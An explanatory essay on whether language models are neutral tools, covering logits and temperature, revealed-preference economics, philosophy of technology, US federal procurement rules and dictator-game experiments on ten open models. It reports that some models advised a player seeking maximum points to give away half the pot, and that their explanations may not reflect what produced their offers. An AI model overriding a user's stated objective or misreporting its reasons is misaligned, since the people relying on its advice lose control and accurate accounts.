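# Are Language Models Neutral Tools, or Do They Have Measurable Tendencies of Their Own?

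## What happens when a language model is asked to choose

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people now use them for decisions about money as well as for writing. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) mentions negotiating for a client, summarising the information behind loan decisions and advising households on saving. People who delegate such tasks rarely state how much return they would give up for safety, or how much profit they would give up for fairness, but the model answers anyway. Some hold that the model is a neutral tool. Others hold that it has measurable tendencies of its own, and still others that the tendencies belong to the situation in which someone places it.

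To say that a language model chooses means only that it outputs one option when it could have output another. For example, a model might be asked to split $100 between itself and a stranger, without being told whose money matters. Economists call this the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to split a sum with another. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, tests ten models whose weights anyone can download on versions of this game. In one version, the user announces a pot of money to divide "between us" and tells the model to pick a proportion, p, to offer. If the user accepts, he gets that proportion and the model keeps the rest. If he refuses, the model keeps everything. The reply must contain a number between 0 and 1.

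Any number the model gives implies some rule for making the trade-off. An offer of 0 fits a rule that only the giver's money matters. An offer of 0.5, roughly what most of the models chose, fits a rule that avoiding an unequal split is worth giving up money. A model could reply with a question ("do you want me to maximise my own share?"), but the required format rules that out, and a program that feeds the answer straight into its next step can't use a question.

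Cook and colleagues also tried a prompt that specifies how to weigh the trade-off. It has the model advise "Player A" and adds that Player A's objective is to get as many points as possible. Without that objective, the instructions leave the trade-off open, and the way the model settles it is its default tendency.

### From a request to an answer

Software first cuts the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these lists through many layers of computation, mixing in information from earlier tokens. By the end, the last token's list reflects the whole request.

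Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the arithmetic that follows. The model holds a second, fixed list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. It multiplies the last position's list with each of these, entry by entry, and adds up the results (plus a small constant for each token). That gives one raw score per token, the logit. A high logit means that the token is a likely continuation of this particular text. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything, so a further formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

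pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program draws a token.

Suppose the $100 request allows only two replies, A for an even split and B for keeping everything, and that the model gives A a logit of 3 and B a logit of 2. At temperature 1 the exponentials are about 20.1 and 7.4, so A gets 20.1 / 27.5, or 73%, and B gets 27%. At temperature 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles both logits, so the gap between them grows from 1 to 2 and A's share rises to 88%.

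| Temperature | A: split evenly (logit 3) | B: keep everything (logit 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 62% | 38% |

Only the gap between the logits matters, so logits of 13 and 12 would give the same table. Temperature never changes which option ranks higher, only how often the lower-ranked one is chosen, but that can matter a good deal. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support system with four possible next steps, in which denying the request has by far the lowest logit. The system denies the request about 0.1% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 7.9% of the time at temperature 2, with the model itself unchanged.

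The program draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose interval contains it. At temperature 1, any number below 0.73 gives A. The program can instead always pick the token with the highest logit. This is called greedy decoding, and it is what a temperature of 0 usually means in practice. Either way, the program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one.

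A single reply at temperature 1 is weak evidence of a model's default tendency, since the model in the table keeps the whole $100 about a quarter of the time. Greedy decoding removes that noise but hides how strong the tendency is. A model with a logit gap of 0.1, which would split 52 to 48 at temperature 1, gives the same answer every time, just as a model with a gap of 10 does. Experimenters therefore either repeat the question many times or read the logits directly.

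Many recent models also generate a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, cites an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning for DeepSeek-R1 on a set of competition mathematics problems. The logits for the final answer then depend on all of that reasoning as well as on the request. Buchanan and Foster avoid this complication by testing only models that skip the reasoning and by accepting a one-token reply, A or B. This gives a clean measurement of a model's quickest answer, which may differ from its answer after a page of reasoning.

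### Where the logits come from

Every logit depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that are set in training and don't change in ordinary use. Training has two stages, and a default tendency could enter at either. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. According to Barolo, one public collection of text, Dolma, contains three trillion tokens, 85% of them from a general crawl of the web. The second stage, post-training, steers the model towards the behaviour its developer wants. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing models for reasoning, uses the term "base" model for the result of pretraining alone and "instruct" model for the result of post-training. In the method that Türkoğlu describes, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models, people first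 wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked answers that the model had produced, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and its predictions served as the reward in further training. About 40 people did this work, most of them English speakers. The extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain the largest model, but people preferred the answers of a small model that had received it to those of a base model more than a hundred times its size.

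### Working back from choices to weights

Economists had to measure trade-offs from the outside long before language models existed. Nobody can observe how much satisfaction a shopper gets from an apple, and what people say about themselves doesn't reliably predict what they do. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed starting from purchases instead. Suppose a shopper buys four apples and two pears on a day when she could also have afforded two apples and four pears. Her purchase reveals that she likes the first basket at least as much as the second. A revealed preference is a preference inferred this way, from what an agent chooses rather than what it says about itself.

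The method includes a test of whether choices are consistent. Suppose prices change and the same shopper now buys the pear-heavy basket, even though the apple-heavy one would have cost less. A utility function is a formula that scores options so that the highest-scoring one is chosen, and no utility function on which more fruit is better can produce both purchases. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a record of purchases contains no contradiction of this kind, including indirect ones that run through several baskets, then some utility function accounts for the whole record. An economist therefore has to show that an agent's choices are consistent before describing what the agent "weighs."

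Once they do, the choices yield numbers. Buchanan and Foster give the example of a menu with two investments, where A has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and B has 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. They score each option as

V = μ − βR

where μ is the expected return, R is the average squared return (the square of the standard deviation plus the square of μ), and β stands for risk aversion, the willingness to give up expected return for less uncertainty. With returns written as decimals, R is 0.0125 for A and 0.0544 for B. B scores higher as long as β is below (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.0544 − 0.0125), which is about 1.67. An agent that picks A has thereby revealed a β above 1.67, and an agent that picks B a β below it. One menu gives only a bound, but a few hundred menus with different returns and risks can pin the number down.

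Language models suit this approach unusually well. Buchanan and Foster show that the softmax formula is identical to the conditional logit, a model that the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s to describe people who choose with some randomness. In McFadden's model, each option has a score plus a random disturbance, and researchers have to estimate the score because they can't observe it. In a language model the score is the logit, which anyone can read directly if the weights are public. For closed models, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, researchers estimate the gaps between logits by sampling. If a closed model picks A in 73 of 100 tries at temperature 1, the estimated gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1, which reverses the calculation in the worked example above.

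This step assumes that the gap in logits comes from the options' return and risk. But the logit for the token "A" may also reflect the letter itself or its place at the top of the list. To the extent that it does, the gap doesn't measure a difference in how the options score on return and risk, so researchers have to test for these effects.

### Tendency, preference, value, bias

Cook and colleagues ask what "hidden preferences" shape language models' outputs, and in the next sentence they write that the models "don't actually want anything". The two remarks are compatible because economists use "preference" in a technical sense that everyday speech lacks, but together they may confuse readers.

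A tendency is a regularity in outputs. A thermostat set to 20 degrees at the factory has one, and so does a model that offers half the pot in nine games out of ten. The word doesn't imply a feeling or a desire in either case. Economists use "preference" more strictly, to mean a ranking of options that stays consistent enough across many choices for a utility function to describe it. A preference in this sense doesn't imply experience either, and choice data cannot settle whether any model has experiences.

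A value is a standard that someone accepts as right and uses to judge conduct, including their own. A person who values fairness will be embarrassed to discover that she has been treating a colleague unfairly. We would expect an even split in a dictator game from an agent with that value, but equally from a program whose training text contained many even splits. A bias is a departure from a benchmark, so the term has no clear meaning until someone names the benchmark. Giving away half is biased if the benchmark is maximising the giver's income, but not if it is equality. A model that picks the first option in a list, regardless of what that option contains, shows a tendency and a bias but no preference about money.

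### Three meanings of "neutral"

The word "neutral" causes the most trouble because it has several meanings. It can mean having no aims of one's own, like a hammer. This is the sense used in the value-neutrality thesis, the claim that a technology has no values of its own and that only its makers' and users' purposes are good or bad. "Neutral" can also mean adding no weighting when the instruction doesn't specify one, or being even-handed between opposed parties, as a referee should be.

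Even ordinary objects can be neutral in one sense but not in another. A spreadsheet template that splits every restaurant bill equally has no aims and treats the diners alike, but it adds a weighting nobody asked for, since the diners might have wanted to pay for their own meals.

Recent work on neutrality in language models mostly concerns even-handedness. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) gives models issues without a clear consensus and counts how often they answer "debatable" or "neutral" or agree with both stances. It also counts how often a model declares a tie when judging between two stances. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that there is no neutral midpoint, because a moderate view is itself a political position and taking no position tends to favour whichever side is already stronger.

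*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which bases its standards on interviews with senior experts, judges a model's neutrality by what the user asked for. A model counts as neutral if it faithfully writes from a perspective the user requested, and it fails if it refuses to engage with that perspective. When the user asks what ought to be done, the model should give a balanced answer without steering them, so a one-sided essay would fail.

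In the $100 game, an offer of half treats the two players evenly. Like any other offer, it also adds a weighting that the request left open, and it doesn't settle whether the model has aims. Cook and colleagues conclude from measured trade-offs that language models are "not neutral computational tools", so their claim is about added weighting. A critic who replies that a model is only a program and wants nothing is talking about aims, and both can be right. In much of the argument over whether language models are neutral, each side uses the word differently.

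## The case that a language model is a neutral tool

The argument that a language model is only a program and wants nothing applies an older claim about tools in general, the value-neutrality thesis, according to which all the good and bad lies in how people use a tool. The same knife can kill an innocent person or peel an orange for a starving one. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), observes that academic philosophers of technology widely reject this thesis, while the public and many developers of technology still take it for granted. He suspects they do so partly because there is no good answer to Joseph Pitt's defence of it in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014).

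### The argument about artifacts

Pitt was responding to arguments like the one that the political theorist Langdon Winner made in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner describes the overpasses above the Long Island parkways near New York, which are too low for a bus to pass beneath. His reasoning comes down to this:

1. The planner Robert Moses chose the low clearance to keep black New Yorkers who relied on buses away from the Long Island beaches.
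2. The bridges turn back every bus, whatever today's drivers and officials intend.
3. So the racism is in the bridges as well as in the man who ordered them.

Later scholars have disputed the story about Moses's motive, and Miller assumes it only for the sake of argument. Without that motive, the bridges would still block buses, but they might reflect a planner's oversight rather than any value. The same problem arises with language models, because a developer may never have decided how its model should split $100.

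Pitt thinks that even the motive wouldn't put a value into the bridge. Miller reconstructs his argument in three steps:

1. If an artifact contains values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify them by examining the artifact.
2. Nobody can identify values by examining an artifact.
3. So artifacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt argues that nobody can identify the values in the overpasses. He imagines an engineering drawing of one and invites the reader to point to the racism. The reader can point to the clearance, but the drawing has many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, and nothing marks one as a value and the rest as engineering. In the finished bridge he finds bricks and stones, and he asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?" He also points out that one object can mean different things to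 different people. The football stadium at Virginia Tech stands for prestige to the university's president, for a professional career to the players, and for everything good about the place to the students. A design can also have effects its designer didn't want. If bus makers had seen the low bridges as a chance to sell lower, cheaper buses, the passengers whom Moses wanted to exclude would have reached the beach.

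Engineers who choose between a proven way of casting a concrete ceiling and a cheaper new one must decide how much evidence of safety is enough, and that depends on how they weigh cost against the risk of a collapse. Pitt grants that the ceiling reflects this weighing, but only in a "trivial sense." He argues that every human decision involves some such weighing, so pointing this out adds nothing about ceilings in particular.

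Miller rejects both premises. He argues that requiring people to be able to find a value confuses whether something is there with whether anyone can detect it. For example, city benches with high bars between the seats keep homeless people from lying down, and they work partly because most passers-by never notice what the bars do. Miller's objection seems right, and this requirement is the weakest point in Pitt's argument.

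Miller argues that people find values in artifacts by reasoning about what a feature is for. Winner's research, for example, began when he wondered why the bridges were so low. Miller proposes that an artifact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, that function requires certain physical features, and those features have no other reasonable justification. His hardest case is the furnaces of the Nazi death camps. They had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and no way to keep each person's ashes separate, and an ordinary crematorium would have had no reason to adopt that design.

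Pitt could answer that the furnaces are only evidence of their designers' values and don't contain those values, just as a fingerprint is only evidence of a burglar. Miller's best reply is that a design can keep having its effects long after attitudes have changed. If Moses did mean to exclude black New Yorkers, his bridges went on doing so long after American attitudes to segregation changed. Likewise, the New York subway's builders made little provision for disabled passengers, and the city would now have to dig up much of it to correct that. This answers the charge of triviality, since few decisions outlast the people who made them in this way.

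Whether the value itself is in the object remains unsettled, because Pitt and Miller define "value" differently. For Pitt, a value is an endorsement of some state of affairs that motivates people to act. For Miller, it is anything that serves as a basis for ranking states of affairs by how much people desire them, or by how things ought to be. Miller fairly objects that Pitt's definition rules out values in objects from the start, but under Miller's own definition it is unclear whether an object can have a value when nobody holds the ranking. This problem arises with language models, because their outputs can rank an even split above a greedy one when nobody has asked for that ranking.

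Pitt worries that people who think machines have values will use them as an excuse, and insists that "you can't blame the machine." Miller replies that people also use neutrality as an excuse. Arms dealers claim that they merely provide tools, and Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote that he had exploited technicians who thought of their work as morally neutral. If a bank uses a language model to make an unfair loan decision, the bank can blame the model, and the developer can say that the model is neutral and that the fault lies in how the bank used it.

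### The version for language models

Someone who accepts Pitt's definition can carry the thesis over to language models with few changes:

1. Only something that endorses one state of affairs over another has values of its own.
2. A language model endorses nothing. It computes scores for possible next tokens from its weights and the text it receives.
3. People chose the training that set those weights, and people write the instructions.
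4. A user who dislikes how the model settles an open trade-off can tell it to settle the trade-off differently.
5. So any values in an answer belong to the developer or the user, and the default tendency is only a setting.

The argument is stronger if its defender admits that models have default tendencies. A word processor opens with margins the user didn't choose, but nobody takes their width for the program's opinion. In the $100 game, telling the model whose money matters is supposed to be like changing the margins. A defender can therefore accept every measurement in the Federal Reserve paper and still reject its conclusion that models aren't neutral, by arguing that the economists measured a default setting.

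*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, supports parts of this picture, though it isn't a full defence of neutrality. It groups AI with electricity and the internet, and describes it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, not as something like a separate species. Its argument about misuse is close to the knife example. Narayanan and Kapoor compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A request for a persuasive email, for example, can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster.

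In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as ways for people to draw on information that others have accumulated, rather than as intelligent agents. On this account, it makes as little sense to ask what a model wants as to ask what a library wants. But a library's staff decide which books to buy and which to shelve at eye level, and a reader who takes the nearest book on a subject relies on those decisions. The comparison therefore supports the claim that models have no aims, but if anything it counts against the claim that they don't favour some information over other information.

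Winner argues that a value can belong to a whole type of artifact or only to particular specimens. Any language model that must answer the $100 question with a number will add some weighting, so having a weighting is a property of the type. The specific weighting, whether half the pot or none of it, is a property of the individual model and can differ between models. A defender of the tool view can accept both points, because every word processor also needs some margin and different programs have different defaults.

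The step about the user's freedom to change the setting is harder to defend, because people can't change a setting they don't know about. Anyone can see a margin on the page, but a person who asks a model to divide her savings between shares and bonds sees only the division. She may assume that it follows from her age and income, when part of it follows from a level of risk aversion she never chose. Miller similarly argues that people stop noticing technology once they are used to it, as they do with their own glasses.

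Colour film is a closer comparison to a language model than margins are. Miller describes how the pigments in early film suited light skin, so photographs of people of colour came out monotonous. The standard card for calibrating colours in development showed a white woman. He takes this as a sign of tacit racist judgments about which customers' needs mattered, although the film doesn't meet his three conditions. Pitt would presumably blame the manufacturers, not the film. But customers got the same photographs whoever was to blame, and they had to know about the problem before they could try to compensate for it.

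Language models fit the neutral-tool view better than bridges do in one respect. Miller relies on concrete being hard to alter, while a user can add a sentence to a prompt in a few seconds. Whether an easily altered tendency still counts against neutrality is a separate question. But software can also go unchanged for decades. Miller cites a 2016 government report that found 1970s computers with 8-inch floppy disks still controlling the US nuclear arsenal. If a company builds a model into its loan processing and nobody revisits the prompt, the default could last as long as the software does.

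### A federal rule for neutral tools

The US government's purchasing rules call for language models to be neutral tools. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only models developed according to two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas," and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example. The order also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible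 to the end user."

The word "tools" suggests something without aims, but the order's purchasing rule would be unnecessary if models could not have them. In the order, Trump complains of biases and agendas "built into AI models." His examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people while making them for people of other races. His complaint is closer to Winner's view of bridges than to Pitt's, because the order treats neutrality as a standard that a model can fail, whereas Pitt considers it a fact about all technology.

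The standard mostly requires even-handedness between political camps, and disclosure where a developer departs from it. Developers can still add weighting, because the standard restricts only judgments that are intentional, partisan or ideological, and hidden from the user. A model that gives away half of every pot or recommends cautious portfolios because its training happened to turn out that way would seem to comply, unless an official decided that favoring equal splits is an ideology. So a model could satisfy the federal rule and still have all the economic tendencies that Buchanan and Foster or the Federal Reserve economists set out to measure.

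The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued instructions on 11 December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI." Agencies must put the principles into the contract terms for any language model they seek to buy after that date. Where practicable, they should also add the principles to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them. OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and set up a way for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to follow the requirements there too.

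OMB relies on paperwork from the seller. At a minimum, an agency must ask for the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints. Where the planned use calls for it, the agency can also ask for the results of bias tests and the methods behind them, such as pairs of matching prompts on political topics, and for any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulation. It can also ask for the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a user's request), particularly as it bears on questions where the information is "subject to individual interpretation." Of these items, the system prompt is the most closely related to default tendencies. OMB says agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights. They can end a contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation.

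OMB does not set a test score that a model must reach to count as neutral. Merve Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. OMB does recognise that the principles matter more for some uses than others. It notes that truth-seeking will probably be more relevant than ideological neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

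Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists the memo as in force until 11 December 2027, when it lapses unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Agencies have applied it unevenly. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, published a draft contract clause in March 2026. According to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026), the draft would have prohibited "partisan or ideological judgments" and let the government suspend a system that didn't comply. GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, effective 19 October. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes a much narrower text that applies only where a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying.

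The prohibition on ideological judgments has been replaced by a requirement that contractors use "reasonable efforts" to build models that prioritise accuracy and objectivity on factual questions, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government kept the right to run automated assessments for, among other things, "unsolicited ideological content," and to suspend a model at any time. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said the changes reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually." In the same article, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected that ideological content could mean very different things to different people.

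The Defense Department kept the original wording. Its guidance, dated 20 October 2026 according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), supplies standard contract language for both principles. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports that the official who issued the guidance called compliance "mandatory" and that contractors have 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output. Units may adapt the language to the risk of each purchase.

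### If full neutrality is out of reach

Some researchers think that no developer could fully meet the standard. FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent 'woke AI'* (2025) quotes a paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that calls true political neutrality in AI "theoretically and practically impossible." Fisher and colleagues make the same case in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* and propose eight techniques for approximating neutrality at three levels. In a single answer, a model can decline to take part, set out several reasonable positions, or state its own lean. For a whole system, the developer can disclose how it tends to respond. Across the market, users can have a choice of models with different leanings.

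The objection succeeds against anyone who promises a perfectly even-handed model. It is weaker against the federal rule, which targets judgments that developers insert on purpose and keep from the user. A developer can leave out such judgments, or publish them, without finding a neutral midpoint. The rule's exception for judgments that are accessible to the user works much like the disclosure that Fisher and colleagues recommend. But complying with the rule can't make a model neutral in the sense of adding nothing, which is what a buyer who reads "neutral tool" in a contract may expect.

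The same difficulty exists outside politics. When a user asks for one portfolio without mentioning risk, any allocation expresses some attitude to risk. Putting everything into cash is very cautious, and an even split between shares and bonds also reflects a particular tolerance for risk. A model could approximate neutrality by offering several portfolios and explaining who might want each one, much as it could set out several reasonable positions on a political question. This works for a person with time to read the explanation, but not for software that needs a single number.

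### What people expect when a model decides for them

If a language model were just a tool for the person using it, a stingy offer should seem equally stingy whether the person made it or had a model make it. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) tested this in two experiments on how people judge such choices. The experiments didn't examine how models behave.

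The first used the dictator game. In September 2025 the researchers recruited a representative UK sample, with 1,153 people remaining after exclusions, and asked them to rate all 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds. Half read that a person had made the division, and half read that this person had delegated it to a language model. The four-point scale ran from "very socially inappropriate" (coded −1) to "very socially appropriate" (coded 1). Participants earned a bonus if their answer to a randomly chosen item matched the most common answer in their group. This gave them a reason to report what they thought others would find acceptable, so the ratings measure a shared norm more than private opinion.

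Both groups rated an equal split highest. But eight of the 11 divisions, including the equal split, got a lower rating when the model had made them, and the gap was generally larger when the person behind the model kept more than half.

The second experiment used the ultimatum game, which adds a right of refusal. One player proposes a division, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. In October 2025 a representative sample of 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer. In one group both players were people, in another a model made the offer on someone's behalf, and in a third a model decided whether to accept. The table shows how ratings changed when a model made the division or the offer in place of a person.

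| Share offered, out of 10 | Change in rating of the division (dictator game) | Change in rating of a rejection (ultimatum game) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| 4 | −0.21 | +0.08 (not significant) |
| 5 | −0.20 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| 6 | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| 8 | −0.06 (not significant) | +0.15 |
| 10 | +0.07 (not significant) | +0.17 |

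A full step on the rating scale is about 0.67, so even the largest of these changes is less than a third of a step. In the dictator game, people marked the model down for ungenerous offers. In the ultimatum game, they found it more acceptable to reject a generous offer if a model had made it, but not a low one. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that the raters were protecting the model's user, who is left with 2 when the model offers 8 out of 10. When a model accepted or rejected offers, its ratings did not differ significantly overall from a human player's (p = 0.17). People seem more comfortable letting a model refuse a deal for them than letting it set the terms.

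These results don't show that people credit models with values of their own. People rated the equal split highest, but its rating still fell by 0.20 when a model chose it, which may mean that participants disliked handing the decision to a machine. The researchers had no group in which the person delegated to something simpler, such as a coin or a fixed formula, so they can't separate the two explanations. People's behaviour may also differ from the norms they report. Niszczota and Antoniou note that in an earlier experiment by Borthakur and colleagues (2025), players were more likely to reject low offers from an AI than from a person and less likely to reject high ones. Both samples come from rich Western countries, and small changes to the rules can alter how people behave in games like these.

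A model that served only its user in a dictator game would keep the whole £10, but participants in both groups disapproved of selfish divisions in their ratings. Giving most of the money away would let the user down. That leaves something near an equal split, which is roughly what most of the models in the Federal Reserve tests offered. A user who gets that answer has little reason to notice that the model made a decision.

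## The case that models carry tendencies of their own

Cook and colleagues argue that the models aren't neutral because their answers follow patterns regular enough to write down as a formula, with numbers for how much weight a model gives to fairness. In their view, this structure goes beyond an even split, which a defender of the tool view could call a default setting. Whether they are right depends on what the models offered and on how much the formula adds to the offers themselves.

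### Ten models, two games and three roles

The ten models came from five developers: Mistral (v0.3, Small 3.1 and Small 3.2), Microsoft (Phi 4 and two versions with extra training in reasoning), Google (Gemma 3), AllenAI (OLMo 2) and Meta (Llama 4 Scout and Maverick). Eight of them have between 7 and 27 billion weights. The two Llama models have roughly 109 and 400 billion, but use only some of them for any one token. The economists wanted models that others could download and run on modest hardware to repeat the work, so they left out closed systems such as GPT-4 and Claude. Their results therefore don't cover the most capable paid systems.

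In this dictator game, the first player keeps the whole pot if the second player refuses the offer. Offering nothing therefore earns the first player the most whatever the second player does, so any offer above zero is a gift.

As a check, the economists also ran what they call the pie game, in which the first player divides the pot between two accounts and the second chooses which one to take. Both a selfish first player and a fair one should divide the pot evenly.

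Each model played each game about 120 times. The pot varied in size, and in some prompts the model had to explain its choice. The prompts also put the model in one of three roles: a player dividing the pot with the user (the first person), Player A in a game against Player B (the third person), or an adviser to a Player A who wants the most points.

In the pie game, seven of the eight models tested gave average offers between 0.49 and 0.53 as advisers, while Mistral Small 3.1 averaged about 0.60. Changing the role or the size of the pot made little difference.

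This check catches a model that can't follow the rules at all, but a model that answers 0.5 to any question about dividing money would pass it. Gemma 3 clearly responded to the rules, since it offered about half in the pie game and nothing in the dictator game. OLMo 2 offered about half in both, so its answers could reflect fairness or a habit of replying with 0.5. A third game with a different best answer, such as 0.3, would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

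### What the models offered

The table gives each model's average offer in the dictator game, as a share of the pot, when the prompt didn't ask for an explanation. The figures come from adding up the coefficients that Cook and colleagues published.

| Model | Adviser, told that Player A wants the most points | Player, first person | Player, third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
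| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Phi 4 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The summary that most models favour equal splits fits the third-person prompt best, where eight of the ten models offered between 0.44 and 0.54 of the pot. Only four did in the first-person prompt, which is closer to how a user would write. Mistral Small 3.2 offered 0.51 as "Player A" but 0.29 when the other player was the user, while Llama 4 Maverick offered more when the other player was the user. Neither prompt said whose money mattered, so both left the trade-off equally open.

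The adviser column is the most useful for testing the tool view, because there the instructions did settle the trade-off. Half of the models then offered 0.06 or less, including three that had given much more as players. A defender of the tool view would expect models to change their behavior in this way when the user states an aim. But OLMo 2 and Phi 4 still advised a player who wanted the most points to give away about half of the pot. Advice that goes against the instructions is a more serious problem for someone who relies on the model than a default that fills a gap in them.

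This may not be a problem of values, though. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 are fairly small models, with 13 billion and 14 billion weights, and either might have misread the game. The adviser prompt also changes both the model's role and whether the objective is stated, compared with the third-person prompt. Cook and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the role, but they never tested an adviser without a stated objective or a player with one, so the objective could explain the whole difference.

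The explanations suggest that some models misunderstood the rules. Phi 4 justified an offer of 0.4 partly by stating that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted." That would be a reason for generosity in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but here a refusal makes the first player richer. Gemma 3 made the same mistake while offering almost nothing: "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing." Cook and colleagues note that the explanations often drew on academic work about these games, and that offers fell when the game was disguised as a currency trade. A model's explanation may not describe what produced its offer. Still, an offer made to avoid a refusal is a bargaining tactic, and anyone who saw only the number would take it for a preference for equality.

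Pot size hardly mattered, which the economists take as a sign of consistent preferences, though a fixed habit of answering 0.5 would produce the same result. Their published coefficients for pot size are zero to three decimal places, which is rather coarse for pots measured in dollars. An effect of 0.0004 per dollar would also round to zero, yet it would shift the offer by 0.2 between a $100 pot and a $600 one. But the standard errors are also tiny, and the economists judged the effect negligible.

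### From offers to a formula

To turn offers into a measure of fairness, Cook and colleagues adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. It gives each offer p a value:

v(p) = (1 − p) − α·max(1 − 2p, 0) − β·max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the share the model keeps. The second is a penalty for keeping more than the other player gets. At an offer of 0.25, for example, the model keeps 0.75, so the gap is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.5α. The third is a penalty for keeping less than the other player gets, and it applies only to offers above half.

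The published estimates are in logarithms, so they need converting before they can go into the formula. For Mistral Small 3.1, the reported 0.423 corresponds to an α of about 1.53, and for Llama 4 Maverick, −1.755 corresponds to about 0.17. The β values are about 2.09 and 3.30. The formula then gives these values:

| Offer | Mistral Small 3.1 (α ≈ 1.53) | Llama 4 Maverick (α ≈ 0.17) |
|---|---|---|
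| 0 | −0.53 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | −0.01 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | −0.79 | −1.40 |

Mistral Small 3.1 does best by splitting the money evenly, and Maverick does best by keeping everything. The best offer changes from nothing to half at α = 0.5. If a model splitting a dollar offers less than half and then adds one cent, it loses that cent but narrows the gap between the players by two cents, which is worth 2α cents to it. Adding the cent is therefore worthwhile only if α is more than 0.5, and in that case so is every further cent until the split is even. Offering more than half loses money and opens a gap in the other player's favor. At exactly α = 0.5, every offer from nothing to half is equally good.

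Real answers vary more than this, so the economists add random noise to the value of each offer and let the model choose among offers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The result is the softmax formula again, with a noise parameter λ in place of the temperature. The economists estimate all three numbers for nine of the models. They could not do this for Gemma 3 because it always offered exactly zero.

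### How much weight the estimates can bear

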